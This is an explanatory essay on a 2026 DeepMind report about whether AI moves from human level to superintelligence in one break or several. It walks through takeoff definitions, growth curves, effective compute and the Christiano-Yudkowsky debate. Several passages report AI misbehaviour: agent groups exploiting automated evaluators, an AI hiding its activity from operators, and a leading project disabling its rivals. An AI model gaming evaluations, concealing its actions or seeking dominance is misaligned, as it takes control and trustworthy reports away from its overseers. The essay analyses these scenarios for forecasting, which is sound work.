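# From human-level AI to superintelligence: one step change or a series of transformations

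## What the question asks

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that "the image of a single transformative step change", in which human-level artificial intelligence (AI) transforms society once, could be inaccurate. A series of transformative changes may be the more apt picture. The report covers the period after an AI system reaches the general level of a human being (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and before one far surpasses humanity (artificial superintelligence, or ASI). Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, published it on 12 June 2026. Its fourteen authors include Shane Legg, who co-founded the laboratory, and Marcus Hutter, who with Legg devised the measure of intelligence that underlies the report.

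Two other views of that period compete with theirs. In the first, AI reaches human level and soon far surpasses it, and the world changes once and abruptly. In the second, AI spreads through firms and institutions over decades, much as electricity did, and no single date stands out.

The paper argues that nobody can rule out a further acceleration of AI progress over the coming years, and that breakthroughs in many fields would then change society repeatedly. The June version says that such acceleration "could imply" a flaw in the single-step picture, which a later revision changes to "would imply". In both versions, the conclusion depends on further acceleration, which the paper presents as possible but does not claim to have established.

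### Human level and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system roughly as intelligent as a single person, and more concretely one at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The median person cannot write commercial software or read a chest scan, so such an AGI need not match a programmer or a radiologist. But current models already outdo people in many respects and mainly lack generality, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks.

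They use "ASI" to mean AI with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, do not qualify because each excels in a single domain. They also compare ASI with groups of people rather than with individuals. One ASI might consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel, and with such a high standard they don't have to decide whether that is one mind or many.

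They measure an ASI against a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of expert-level people working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They compare the group's size to that of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI reliably outperforms such a group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000 experts, that amounts to 200,000 person-years of skilled work within a year.

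The definition fixes human tools at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a comparison with "humans" would otherwise have no fixed level. Without a fixed date, a group of humans could in the extreme case match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. The paper also considers a definition under which a system counts as ASI once a large group of humans can add practically nothing to its performance, but sets it aside partly because it might put the bar a good deal higher still.

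The two definitions are far apart. A system at expert level on a broad set of tasks, but no better than expert on any, would fall between them, although the authors grant that many would already call it superintelligent. How abrupt the transition looks therefore depends partly on how a writer defines AGI and ASI. Legg has used a more demanding definition of AGI elsewhere. In September 2026 he, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis introduced the DeepMind Institute, a Google platform for essays on AGI. According to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the launch essay reserves the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Under that definition, AGI arrives later and is closer to ASI.

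Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, on which AGI and ASI need a clear distance between them but no exact thresholds. They support this view informally with the Legg-Hutter score, proposed in 2007, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a task halves the task's weight. Nobody can compute the score, but by definition the highest possible one belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that real machines can only approximate.

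### Smoothness, speed and social change

A step change is a large change within a time that is short compared with what comes before and after. The phrase can also refer to size alone. Genewein and colleagues describe ASI as "a clear step change" above the human median, but leave open how long it takes to cross that gap. Debates about a step change often treat three separate questions as one: whether capability grows smoothly or in jumps, how fast it grows, and whether society changes once or many times.

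The smoothness of progress is separate from its speed. If a laboratory released a new model every week, each 5 per cent more capable than the last on some agreed scale, no single release would attract much attention, yet after a year the models would be more than twelve times as capable. If progress instead stood still for a decade and then a new method tripled capability overnight, the jump would be obvious, but average growth over the ten years would be less than 12 per cent a year.

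DeepMind's safety researchers considered the continuity of AI progress separately from its speed in a 2025 paper. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), they expect development to be "locally continuous", with no large jump between one system and the next in a line of iteratively developed models. They also allow that AI may come to automate AI research and so speed it up. Genewein and colleagues take a similar position, with what they call low confidence. They think AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to move relatively smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI, unless AI that improves AI causes a dramatic acceleration.

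Smoothness also depends on what one measures. In theory, the Legg-Hutter score rises smoothly as an agent with ideal algorithms gets more computing power. Genewein and colleagues point out that real systems may have jagged profiles, far above people on some tasks and below them on others, and their progress may be just as uneven. A model's average score over a thousand tasks could rise by a steady two points a year while the model goes from useless to reliable on one of those tasks within a month, which would be a shock to someone whose job consists of that task.

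Smooth improvement can also cause abrupt social change. Suppose that firms pay a bookkeeper 25 dollars an hour, and that an AI system does the same work for 60. The system's price falls steadily by a third each year, to 40 dollars, then about 27, then about 18. Hardly any firm has a reason to switch until the third year, when nearly all of them do. Bookkeepers then lose most of their work in the time it takes to renew contracts.

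Conversely, capability can jump while the industry using it changes at its usual pace. Suppose a new training method gives a laboratory, overnight, a system that designs far better power-station turbines than any engineering firm can. These turbines last forty years, so utilities replace about one in forty each year. Ten years after the jump, three quarters of the turbines in service would still be of the old design.

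Any general-purpose technology has many such thresholds, in different trades and at different levels of capability or cost. Whether people experience one upheaval or several depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how quickly the technology passes them. A rapid series of changes can look like a single break, even if the technology improves smoothly throughout.

### Measuring jumps and takeoffs

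A discontinuity is a jump above the past trend. Researchers measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a test score has risen by 2 points a year for a long time and then rises by 22 points in one year, the extra 20 points make a discontinuity of ten years.

When a quantity grows by a constant percentage, a jump is counted in doublings instead. A 32-fold jump is five doublings. That equals ten years of progress if the quantity had been doubling every two years, but only about a year and a half if it had been growing tenfold every year. Even a large advance is therefore a small discontinuity if the earlier trend was steep enough, so a finding that AI shows no large discontinuities would be compatible with very rapid change.

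In discussions of speed, "takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The length matters chiefly because it limits how people can respond. Governments could pass new laws and build new institutions during a takeoff lasting decades, but one lasting a few days would end before most of them had met to discuss it.

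Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test, based on economic output, in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. For comparison, at 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double.

Suppose annual growth rises to 10 per cent, then 15, 25 and 30. Output slightly more than doubles over those four years, before it has doubled in any single year, so this is a slow takeoff. If growth instead stays at 3 per cent until a year in which output doubles, the takeoff is fast. Output also doubles over the four years ending with that year, but those four years do not finish before the one-year doubling begins, so they do not count. Even Christiano's slow takeoff involves average growth of 19 per cent a year over four years, far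 faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Bostrom measures the speed of takeoff by how fast capability grows, while Christiano measures it by how fast economic output responds. A system could go from human level to superintelligence inside a laboratory in a week, which Bostrom would call a fast takeoff, and the world economy might still respond gradually enough to pass Christiano's test for a slow one. Two writers who disagree over whether takeoff will be "slow" may therefore expect the same events.

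Genewein and colleagues mention a rougher economic measure, "economic compression", such as a century's worth of traditional growth within a single decade. A century of growth at 2 per cent a year multiplies output about sevenfold. To fit that into ten years, the economy would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year, slightly faster than in Christiano's four-year doubling. Genewein and colleagues distinguish these economic effects from progress in AI capability, which for them includes both doing tasks that no system could do before and doing familiar tasks with fewer resources. They treat progress in society as separate from both and much harder to quantify.

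### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Forecasts of takeoff depend heavily on the shape of the growth curve the forecaster assumes. Under exponential growth, a quantity increases by the same factor in every equal period, so its doubling time is constant. If it starts at 1 and doubles every 12 months, it reaches 2 after one year, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. The total time approaches 24 months but never exceeds it. The quantity reaches 8 times its starting size at 21 months and passes 1,000 times with less than a day left.

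The two curves differ in how their speed of increase depends on their size. With a starting size of 1, the exponential curve after t months is 2^(t/12), and its speed of increase is proportional to its size. The hyperbolic curve is 1/(1 − t/24), and its speed of increase is proportional to the square of its size. At month 24 the denominator becomes zero and the curve goes to infinity, at a point mathematicians call a singularity. Nothing physical grows to infinity, so a real process can follow a hyperbolic curve only until it reaches some limit. People discuss this curve in debates about AI because AI that speeds up AI research might, for a time, produce growth of this kind.

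S-shaped growth begins much like exponential growth, then slows as it nears a ceiling. The table compares the three, with a starting size of 1, an initial doubling time of about 12 months, and a ceiling of 100 for the S-shaped curve.

| Months elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 4 | no finite value | 3.9 |
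| 60 | 32 | – | 24 |
| 120 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

An observer could hardly tell the exponential curve from the S-shaped one for the first two years, although they differ by a factor of eleven after ten years. Hyperbolic growth can be just as hard to recognise if the feedback is weak. If each doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, then 10.8, then 9.7, and the singularity comes after ten years. The second doubling ends after 22.8 months, compared with 24 on the exponential curve, and ordinary measurement error could easily hide the difference.

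Genewein and colleagues describe the same difficulty in practical terms. AI may accelerate research, but research also takes more and more effort to sustain its pace, and these two tendencies are often exponential processes "racing against each other". The long-run outcome depends on the difference between their growth rates, which is hard to measure at the start and may change later. They therefore recommend that forecasters use several quantitative models and revise them often.

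### Effective compute

These curves most often apply to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the computation, a laboratory that adopts it has, in effect, twice the hardware. With this adjustment, a single number can measure progress in both chips and software.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective compute from three factors. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, investment in computing grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Each gain builds on the others, so they multiply to give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year. At that rate, effective compute doubles roughly every 3.6 months and grows a thousandfold in three years.

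The tenfold yearly growth is the product of three factors. With hardware improvements alone, the total would double about every 20 months. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors continued as before, the total would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of tenfold, or about 1,800-fold over five years instead of 100,000-fold. Steady tenfold yearly growth is exponential, and it would become hyperbolic only if the yearly factor kept rising along with the total.

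Effective compute is an input, and no one knows the rate at which it translates into capability. Genewein and colleagues list this as the main uncertainty about further scaling, because gains might come smoothly or in spikes, and they might diminish. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can take over bookkeeping at ten times today's effective compute, laboratory work at a hundred times and the management of building sites at a thousand times. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, these changes would arrive one year apart. If only hardware improved, at 1.5 times a year, they would arrive nearly six years apart, and people would experience them as distinct events. On the hyperbolic curve in the table, bookkeeping would change after almost 22 months, laboratory work about nine weeks later, and building-site management within another week.

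## The case for a series of transformations

Genewein and colleagues argue that human level is one point on a longer scale, that machines gain from extra computing power in ways people cannot, and that progress would be unlikely to stop exactly at human level. They add that several routes lead beyond that level and can run in parallel. AI could then bring breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology, and these would change society repeatedly. They defend the claims about technology at much greater length than the claim about society.

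### Why progress might not stop at human level

If intelligence is a continuum, human level has no special meaning for a machine. The theory of AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of the scale, gives this idea some support. Researchers have devised algorithms that approximate AIXI and are certain to improve with more computing power, and nothing in the theory makes them level off at human level. However, the simplest of these algorithms need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in intelligence. The theory therefore allows for intelligence above human level but doesn't show that anyone could get enough computing power to reach it.

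Differences between computers and brains give the claim firmer support. A language model can take in several books within seconds. Its operator can speed up its reasoning with more hardware, have it follow many lines of thought at once, and give it a far larger working memory than any person has. The operator can also move the program to a better computer, copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and pause or restart the copies. Training adjusts numbers inside a model, so a developer can combine what identical copies have learned by averaging their adjustments.

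Suppose a government suddenly needs ten thousand specialists in an obscure branch of tax law. Each human specialist takes years to train, and training one does nothing for the others. With AI, the government could train one system, copy it ten thousand times, and switch the copies off when the work is done.

Genewein and colleagues expect faster computers to help AI more than they help people, so the gap should widen as computing power grows. They concede that AI has some disadvantages. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence also argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can exchange information only slowly. Machines that exchange information quickly may never need such models and so may never acquire them.

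The advantages of copying matter most if individual models stop improving. Suppose the first AGI is so expensive that its developer can run only 1,000 copies, and no better model ever follows. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the developer can run 10,000 copies after one year. After five years, it can run 100 million copies, or 1 million that each work 100 times as fast. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, estimate that the number of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 copies would become almost 10 billion in five years.

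Genewein and colleagues think large enough groups of human-level systems would probably exceed human abilities, at least quantitatively. Progress would halt at exactly human level only if several of the obstacles they discuss were impassable.

But there are reasons to expect some of those obstacles near human level. Today's models learn largely from what people have written. Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed that such systems can recombine human concepts but cannot discover fundamentally new ones, which could cap any single system at roughly the level of AGI. Developers also judge many systems against human answers, a method that fails once people can no longer give better answers than the systems. If either obstacle holds individual systems near human level, further progress would depend on what groups of them can do.

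### Four pathways in parallel

The four pathways from AGI to ASI are scaling up computing power, models and data; a fundamentally different kind of AI; groups of AI systems that achieve more together than apart; and AI that speeds up AI research. Progress can happen on all four at once, and gains on one can increase gains on another. If a new algorithm makes each system three times as efficient, the same budget runs three times as many copies. If better organisation then doubles what each copy contributes, the group's output rises sixfold, and some of the copies can work on the next algorithm.

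The pathways can also partly replace one another. If making models larger stops improving them, laboratories have more reason to look for a new design. A complete halt is therefore less likely than the failure of any one pathway, but how much less likely depends on whether the pathways would fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each pathway has a 50 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is then about 6 per cent if the failures are independent, and 50 per cent if they share a single cause.

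Genewein and colleagues give no such probabilities, but the routes they describe have many of the same needs. Larger groups of agents require proportionately more computing power and energy. Automated researchers still have to train models and wait for experimental results. A lasting shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress through scaling, collectives and automated research alike. A new kind of AI would avoid that slowdown only if it needed far fewer chips and much less electricity.

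### Cognitive industrialization

Society could face disruption even if the most capable AI systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues point out that better hardware and software could still make existing abilities cheap and widely available. They call this "cognitive industrialization", meaning standardising automated mental work and building large-scale infrastructure to supply it.

Their example is a workload that costs 1 billion dollars today. If its cost falls fourfold every year, it will cost just under 1,000 dollars after ten years, a reduction by a factor of 4^10, or about 1.05 million. The table shows the cost over the decade, with a rough guess at who might pay for such work at each stage.

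| Years elapsed | Cost of the same workload | Possible buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | a government or one of the largest companies |
| 1 | $250 million | a large company |
| 3 | $15.6 million | a medium-sized company |
| 5 | $977,000 | a university department |
| 7 | $61,000 | a small business |
| 10 | $954 | a household |

The capability in this example stays the same, but it affects different people at different times. A pharmaceutical company might reorganise its research in the second year, while a village school first considers using the same system in the ninth. If one group of buyers has a hundred times the budget of another, it gets access about three years and four months earlier. This example gives the paper's most concrete reason to expect several transformations, because the intervals follow from differences in buyers' budgets and require no new breakthrough.

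The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. They would fall 4.5-fold a year, slightly faster than in the example, under the yearly factors behind their estimate of effective compute (1.5 for hardware and 3 for algorithms). But the factor of 3 describes the cost of training a model to a given standard, and the cost of running one may fall at a different rate. The factor also reflects a large research effort, which investors might cut if the best systems stopped improving. With hardware gains alone, the billion-dollar workload would still cost about 17 million dollars after ten years and would take 34 years to reach 1,000 dollars. At that pace, cognitive industrialization would resemble the slow spread of earlier technologies.

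Lower prices also help only with work that AI can already do at a higher price. If no system can reliably manage a building site, making systems cheaper won't change that. Giving a model more computing time for each problem can extend its abilities, but Genewein and colleagues note that the gains plateau fairly quickly in today's models.

### Does acceleration imply a series?

In their abstract, Genewein and colleagues base their conclusion only on the possibility of further acceleration. But an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster, would also involve acceleration, so this possibility alone does not favour a series of transformations over a single step change.

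If AI continues to improve after AGI, later systems can bring further upheavals. This counts against one version of the single-step picture, in which AGI transforms society and society then settles into a new normal. The abstract seems to describe this version, since it refers to a step change "caused by the introduction of human-level AGI".

Many people who expect a single break think AGI will lead to ASI within months or less, and they count that whole period as the break. Acceleration makes their view more likely to be right.

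Other things being equal, people would recognise a series of transformations most easily if progress slowed down. Suppose that five transformations follow AGI, and each needs ten times as much effective compute as the one before. If each tenfold increase takes a year, the transformations arrive a year apart. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all five arrive within two years, the last three within little more than five months. Courts, schools and parliaments would hardly have begun to respond to one before the next arrived. If each tenfold increase instead takes 50 per cent longer than the last, the five transformations spread over 13 years, with about five years between the last two.

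The case therefore needs a reason why the changes would happen separately even when AI improves quickly. Elsewhere in the paper, Genewein and colleagues discuss limits that could provide one, although they don't use them for this purpose. AI can speed up the thinking involved in research, but chemical reactions and construction still take time. Nobody can simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to do without observation. A sudden advance in AI might therefore transform society in stages, changing mathematics within months and drug development only years later, after trials in patients.

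No one knows what those stages would contain. Genewein and colleagues consider it impossible to say today whether ASI could cure all kinds of diseases or make fusion power practical. Known theoretical limits are of little help, because a problem that can't feasibly be solved exactly may still have a very good approximate solution. For example, no computer will play provably perfect chess, yet existing programs far surpass the best human players. It is hard to test the prediction that a series of transformations will occur without a list of them, or even an order.

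The paper also lacks a developed theory of social change. It limits its subject to technology and only briefly describes societies as moving between temporary equilibria as political actions and reactions push against each other. That description fits a series of transformations, but the paper offers no historical evidence for it.

Their description of ASI as a "step change" is compatible with a series of transformations, because the phrase refers to the size of the gap in capability. They also use it for a population of millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first ones. Society could cross a gap of that size over fifteen years and go through several transformations on the way.

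### Hedges and revisions

Genewein and colleagues are cautious about the whole argument. In their introduction, they leave open whether to expect explosive change over months or slow shifts over decades. They allow that AGI may be a "normal technology", with effects that are no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. They also say their list of pathways and obstacles is probably incomplete.

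Others dropped some of this caution when they retold the argument. Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in software usability, turned the paper into a comic book in the week of its release. His summary says the paper argues that "we should expect" a sequence of accelerating transformations, but the abstract says only that this "might" be a more apt picture than a single step.

Near the end of the paper, Genewein and colleagues make the more specific forecast that press accounts attribute to it. They predict, with low confidence, that AI progress will either halt before AGI or continue fairly smoothly to weak ASI. They define that halt loosely enough to include one at which AI systems still gain little from working in groups.

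The forecast assumes no dramatic acceleration from recursive self-improvement, so it only compares a smooth passage with a halt. It does not estimate how likely a smooth passage is compared with an explosion, which the paper cannot exclude, so it is not evidence against a sharp break. The paper does commit to some extent on timing, stating that nobody can easily dismiss the possibility of reaching ASI within the next decade or two.

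The paper has changed since June. Early accounts list six bottlenecks, but the revision of 11 November 2026 has seven. The seventh appears to be the "evaluation problem", since that passage discusses incidents from the summer, after the first version came out. In those incidents, groups of AI agents under strong pressure to reach a goal found ways to do so that their automated evaluators did not anticipate. Developers also lack a practical test of general intelligence above human level.

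This bottleneck matters to the forecast because AI needs a reliable measure of improvement if it is to improve AI without human help. With a faulty measure, it may only get better at exploiting the fault. The revision therefore adds a reason to doubt an explosion. It also adds a reason to doubt a smooth passage to ASI, because developers who cannot measure progress may struggle to improve their systems.

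### An older argument for gradual change

Christiano reached a related conclusion in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) by considering how competing developers behave. He observes that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version. The worse version may be slower, more expensive or less reliable. If many developers pursue the same goal and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build it first.

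On this view, somebody will have an AI that can raise world output by, say, half in a year before anyone has one that can double it. Christiano expected the two to be years apart, rather than months or decades. The most powerful systems would then enter a world that weaker ones had already transformed.

Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the best counterexample to gradual progress. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers could not approach the atomic bomb through a series of slightly weaker ones. He saw no equally strong reason to expect such a gap in AI.

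Christiano explains why companies would use each intermediate system instead of waiting for a better one, which Genewein and colleagues do not address. They list ways in which AI might continue to improve after AGI, while his argument implies that large changes begin before the most powerful systems arrive. Together, the two arguments imply that AGI need not be the first transformation or the last.

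Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued for a sudden takeoff, replied to Christiano in a 2021 written exchange. He accepted that weaker systems come before stronger ones but denied that the weaker ones must transform the economy first. He argued that regulation keeps new technology out of large sectors such as housing and medicine, so AI could become dangerously capable while economic output kept growing at its usual rate.

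Yudkowsky also appealed to human evolution. Our ancestors' brains changed gradually, but earlier hominids did not have even a hundredth of modern technology. Some abilities may bring large rewards only beyond a threshold. Christiano had already addressed this comparison in his essay, arguing that evolution was not selecting our ancestors for their ability to develop technology, so their progress towards it could be uneven. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on whatever makes their systems useful, so they should find the intermediate gains.

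If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, AI may advance in small steps while most of society notices little until late. Falling prices would weaken this objection in fields that anyone may enter, such as software, but would do little where the law requires a licensed doctor. If he is right about thresholds, the intermediate systems would lack the decisive ability, and society would get no early warning, even with low prices and permissive laws.

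### Preparing for repeated change

If AI transforms society repeatedly, governments cannot prepare for it just once. Genewein and colleagues therefore want AI laboratories, private research organisations and public institutions to make forecasting a permanent activity. Forecasters would track quantities such as the cost of computation and AI's productivity in particular industries, and look for thresholds that distinguish one future from another. For example, an intelligence explosion would become more plausible if AI took over a steadily growing share of AI research and each new generation arrived sooner than the last. If costs fell but abilities did not improve, cognitive industrialization would be the better description.

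Forecasters would also need tests that still work above human level. AI systems could compete against each other, which is how people already rank chess programs that no human can beat. AI could also devise tasks for other AI, or researchers could infer ability from gains in economic productivity. Genewein and colleagues warn that without suitable tests and sufficiently open-ended tasks, people might have an ASI and fail to recognise it.

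Researchers would also have to work out how humans can direct very large groups of agents that work far faster than people do and produce more than anyone can read. Economists and governments would have to consider what happens to the social contract if capital replaces labour as the main economic resource. The paper calls for many disciplines to study these effects now, regardless of when AGI may arrive, because some of the answers will take a long time to find.

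Governments could also limit the pace of AI research to give society more time to adapt. Genewein and colleagues think this might work, but they doubt that rival states would agree on common limits. They also report the objection that limits would delay advances in medicine and climate science. If Christiano is right, governments would at least gain experience from several years of disruption by weaker systems before the most powerful ones arrived, whereas they would gain little if Yudkowsky is right.

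## The case for a single sharp break

Yudkowsky's doubts about early warnings belong to an older view that machines will pass human level and soon leave people so far behind that everything important changes at once. The view goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

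The argument has a gap, because each machine can improve on the last without an explosion. If the first redesign makes a machine 10 per cent better, and each later redesign brings half the percentage gain of the one before, no machine in the series will be more than about 21 per cent better than the original.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. If these returns are poor, progress stalls and life goes on much as before. If they are moderate, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy. If they are high and quick, a single system may get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky considers this last outcome the most likely.

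Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, expressed the same question as a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose, in made-up units, that engineers apply 12 units of effort a month to a system with a recalcitrance of 4. Dividing effort by recalcitrance gives a gain of 3 points a month. If the system then adds 24 units of its own, it gains 9 points a month, but if recalcitrance has also tripled, it still gains only 3.

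Bostrom used the word "crossover" for the point at which a system contributes more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. He expected growth to become explosive after that point under a fairly wide range of assumptions. In one illustration, a system's ability doubles every 18 months before the crossover and then grows a thousandfold in the 18 months after it. He concluded that a takeoff lasting from minutes to a few years was more likely than one lasting decades, though he could not rule out the slower kind.

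He also gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance near human level. An AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old, but reads as fast as a program built to extract facts from millions of web pages, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Its owners could also buy more computers once it proved useful. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, objected that such gains can happen only once and that developers have probably used them up already. The objection is stronger now, at least for reading, because today's language models already get most of their ability from human writing.

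Nobody knows the values to put into the formula, so it does not favour a sharp break by itself. People who expect one rely on further arguments about human evolution, abilities with thresholds, and the advantage of being first.

### A modest change in brains

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have mostly the same parts. Yet people have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees have almost no technology. If a modest change in brains can make that much difference, a modest change in an AI might too.

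Yudkowsky develops this into an argument about returns. Natural selection acts on random mutations without foresight, and it worked in much the same way throughout the last few million years. If intelligence became ever harder to improve, each step should have taken far longer than the last. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that this comparison is very oversimplified.

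He finds further evidence in the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra thinking had brought our ancestors very little, their brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, because a smaller brain could have done the same work on less food. Their brains grew instead, so better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

Our ancestors could not use their growing intelligence to redesign their own brains, but an AI might be able to redesign itself. Yudkowsky infers that if steady pressure from natural selection was enough to produce human intelligence, an AI that uses its growing intelligence to improve itself should improve at an accelerating rate.

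Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness. The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument. Suppose a breeder selects dogs for coat colour. Their herding ability might stay the same for fifty generations and then change abruptly by accident. If the breeder selects for herding instead, each generation should be slightly better at it.

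Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that this explains how evolution could have missed the intermediate stages but doesn't show that any exist. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping flint and outwitting other humans, and the same brains later built nuclear power stations. A small number of genetic changes made a huge range of abilities possible together. Yudkowsky takes this as strong evidence that some designs for a mind bring many abilities at once, and he thinks AI developers could come across such a design before weaker systems have transformed the economy.

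He conceded that systems trained like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might develop somewhat more gradually. Events since then have favoured Christiano on this point. Language models became useful to programmers while they were still far worse than people at many other things, so at least some of the intermediate stages exist. A later design could still be of the kind Yudkowsky describes.

Another explanation for the human leap is that language let knowledge accumulate over generations, an ability a species can acquire only once. If shared knowledge, more than better brains, accounts for the gap between humans and chimpanzees, a further improvement in intelligence need not bring a similar leap. Yudkowsky answers that humanity may have only barely acquired this ability, since people still pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while AI systems could copy theirs whole. He also points out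 that the printing press seems to have brought enormous gains long after the invention of writing.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with evolution altogether. The argument he criticises is that evolution, a slow process, produced people, who learn much faster, and that AI training will likewise produce something inside the model that learns faster than the training itself. In any case, the human leap is a single example with several possible causes, all in the same lineage. It shows that a sudden gain in power is possible, but gives little idea of how likely one is in AI.

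### Abilities that pay off only when complete

Some abilities are worth little until they are complete. Bostrom imagines an AI with two parts, one that uses specialised techniques and one that can reason about anything. The system always gives the better of their answers. Suppose the specialised part scores 60 on a test, while the general part starts at 20 and gains 5 points a month. For eight months the system stays at 60 and seems to have stalled. It then starts to gain 5 points a month, although the general part has been improving at that rate all along.

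In this example the score starts to climb suddenly but never jumps. A sharp break requires the general part either to improve very quickly or to start improving itself once it is good enough. Yudkowsky illustrates the second possibility with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits an atom in the pile, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and levels off if it leads to fewer than one.

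Fermi had calculated that the pile would cross this line between its 56th and 57th layers. The last layer was much like the others, but adding it let the reaction sustain itself. Each neutron then produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the same average on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and grown about a thousandfold in one second.

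Yudkowsky uses Fermi's uranium pile to show that adding more of the same ingredient can change the behaviour of a whole system, though he does not claim that AI must behave like uranium. He also uses it to show that Fermi was safe because he understood the process in advance. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting when a system will start to improve itself without levelling off.

Christiano's argument about competing developers also applies here. Customers will buy a translation program that gets nine sentences in ten right, so somebody will sell one before anyone has a perfect version. Even if individual tasks have sharp thresholds, AI crosses them at different times, so the economy as a whole should change more gradually than any one task.

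Yudkowsky answers that there may be no market for AI that falls just short of the most important thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of its activity from its operators would have good reason not to try anything, because they would catch it, while one that could hide everything could act freely. Partial success also earns little where something else causes the delay. If a vaccine takes a year to approve, designing it in an hour rather than a day hardly matters, and AI makes a large difference only once it can somehow get past the approval process.

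Yudkowsky's own earlier example of a threshold has since been partly tested. In 2013 he suggested that a self-improving AI might gain great physical power by learning to predict the structure of proteins. It could then order custom-made proteins from laboratories by email, build molecular factories from them, and use those to make better computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted protein structures well enough to start replacing laboratory methods, which the first AlphaFold could not do. This crossed a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky describes but did not transform the world, as he noted in 2021. AlphaFold does not refute his scenario, which also required a system with general intelligence and aims of its own, but it does show that an ability he expected of a runaway AI can arrive separately, in a specialised program.

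### When the leader pulls away

A sharp break would matter most if one project gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. He looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, and found that the second country trailed the first by one month in human spaceflight, 49 months with the atomic bomb and 60 months with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. If AI projects are typically months or years apart, and a takeoff lasts only days, the leading project will complete its takeoff before the next one starts.

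Even a takeoff lasting a year could leave one clear winner. Bostrom supposes that a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and then three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months later. When the leader finishes in month 12, the rival is still three months short of the crossover. The leader is still only six months ahead, but it now has a superintelligence, while the rival's system still depends mainly on human engineers. The leader could use those six months to disable its rival.

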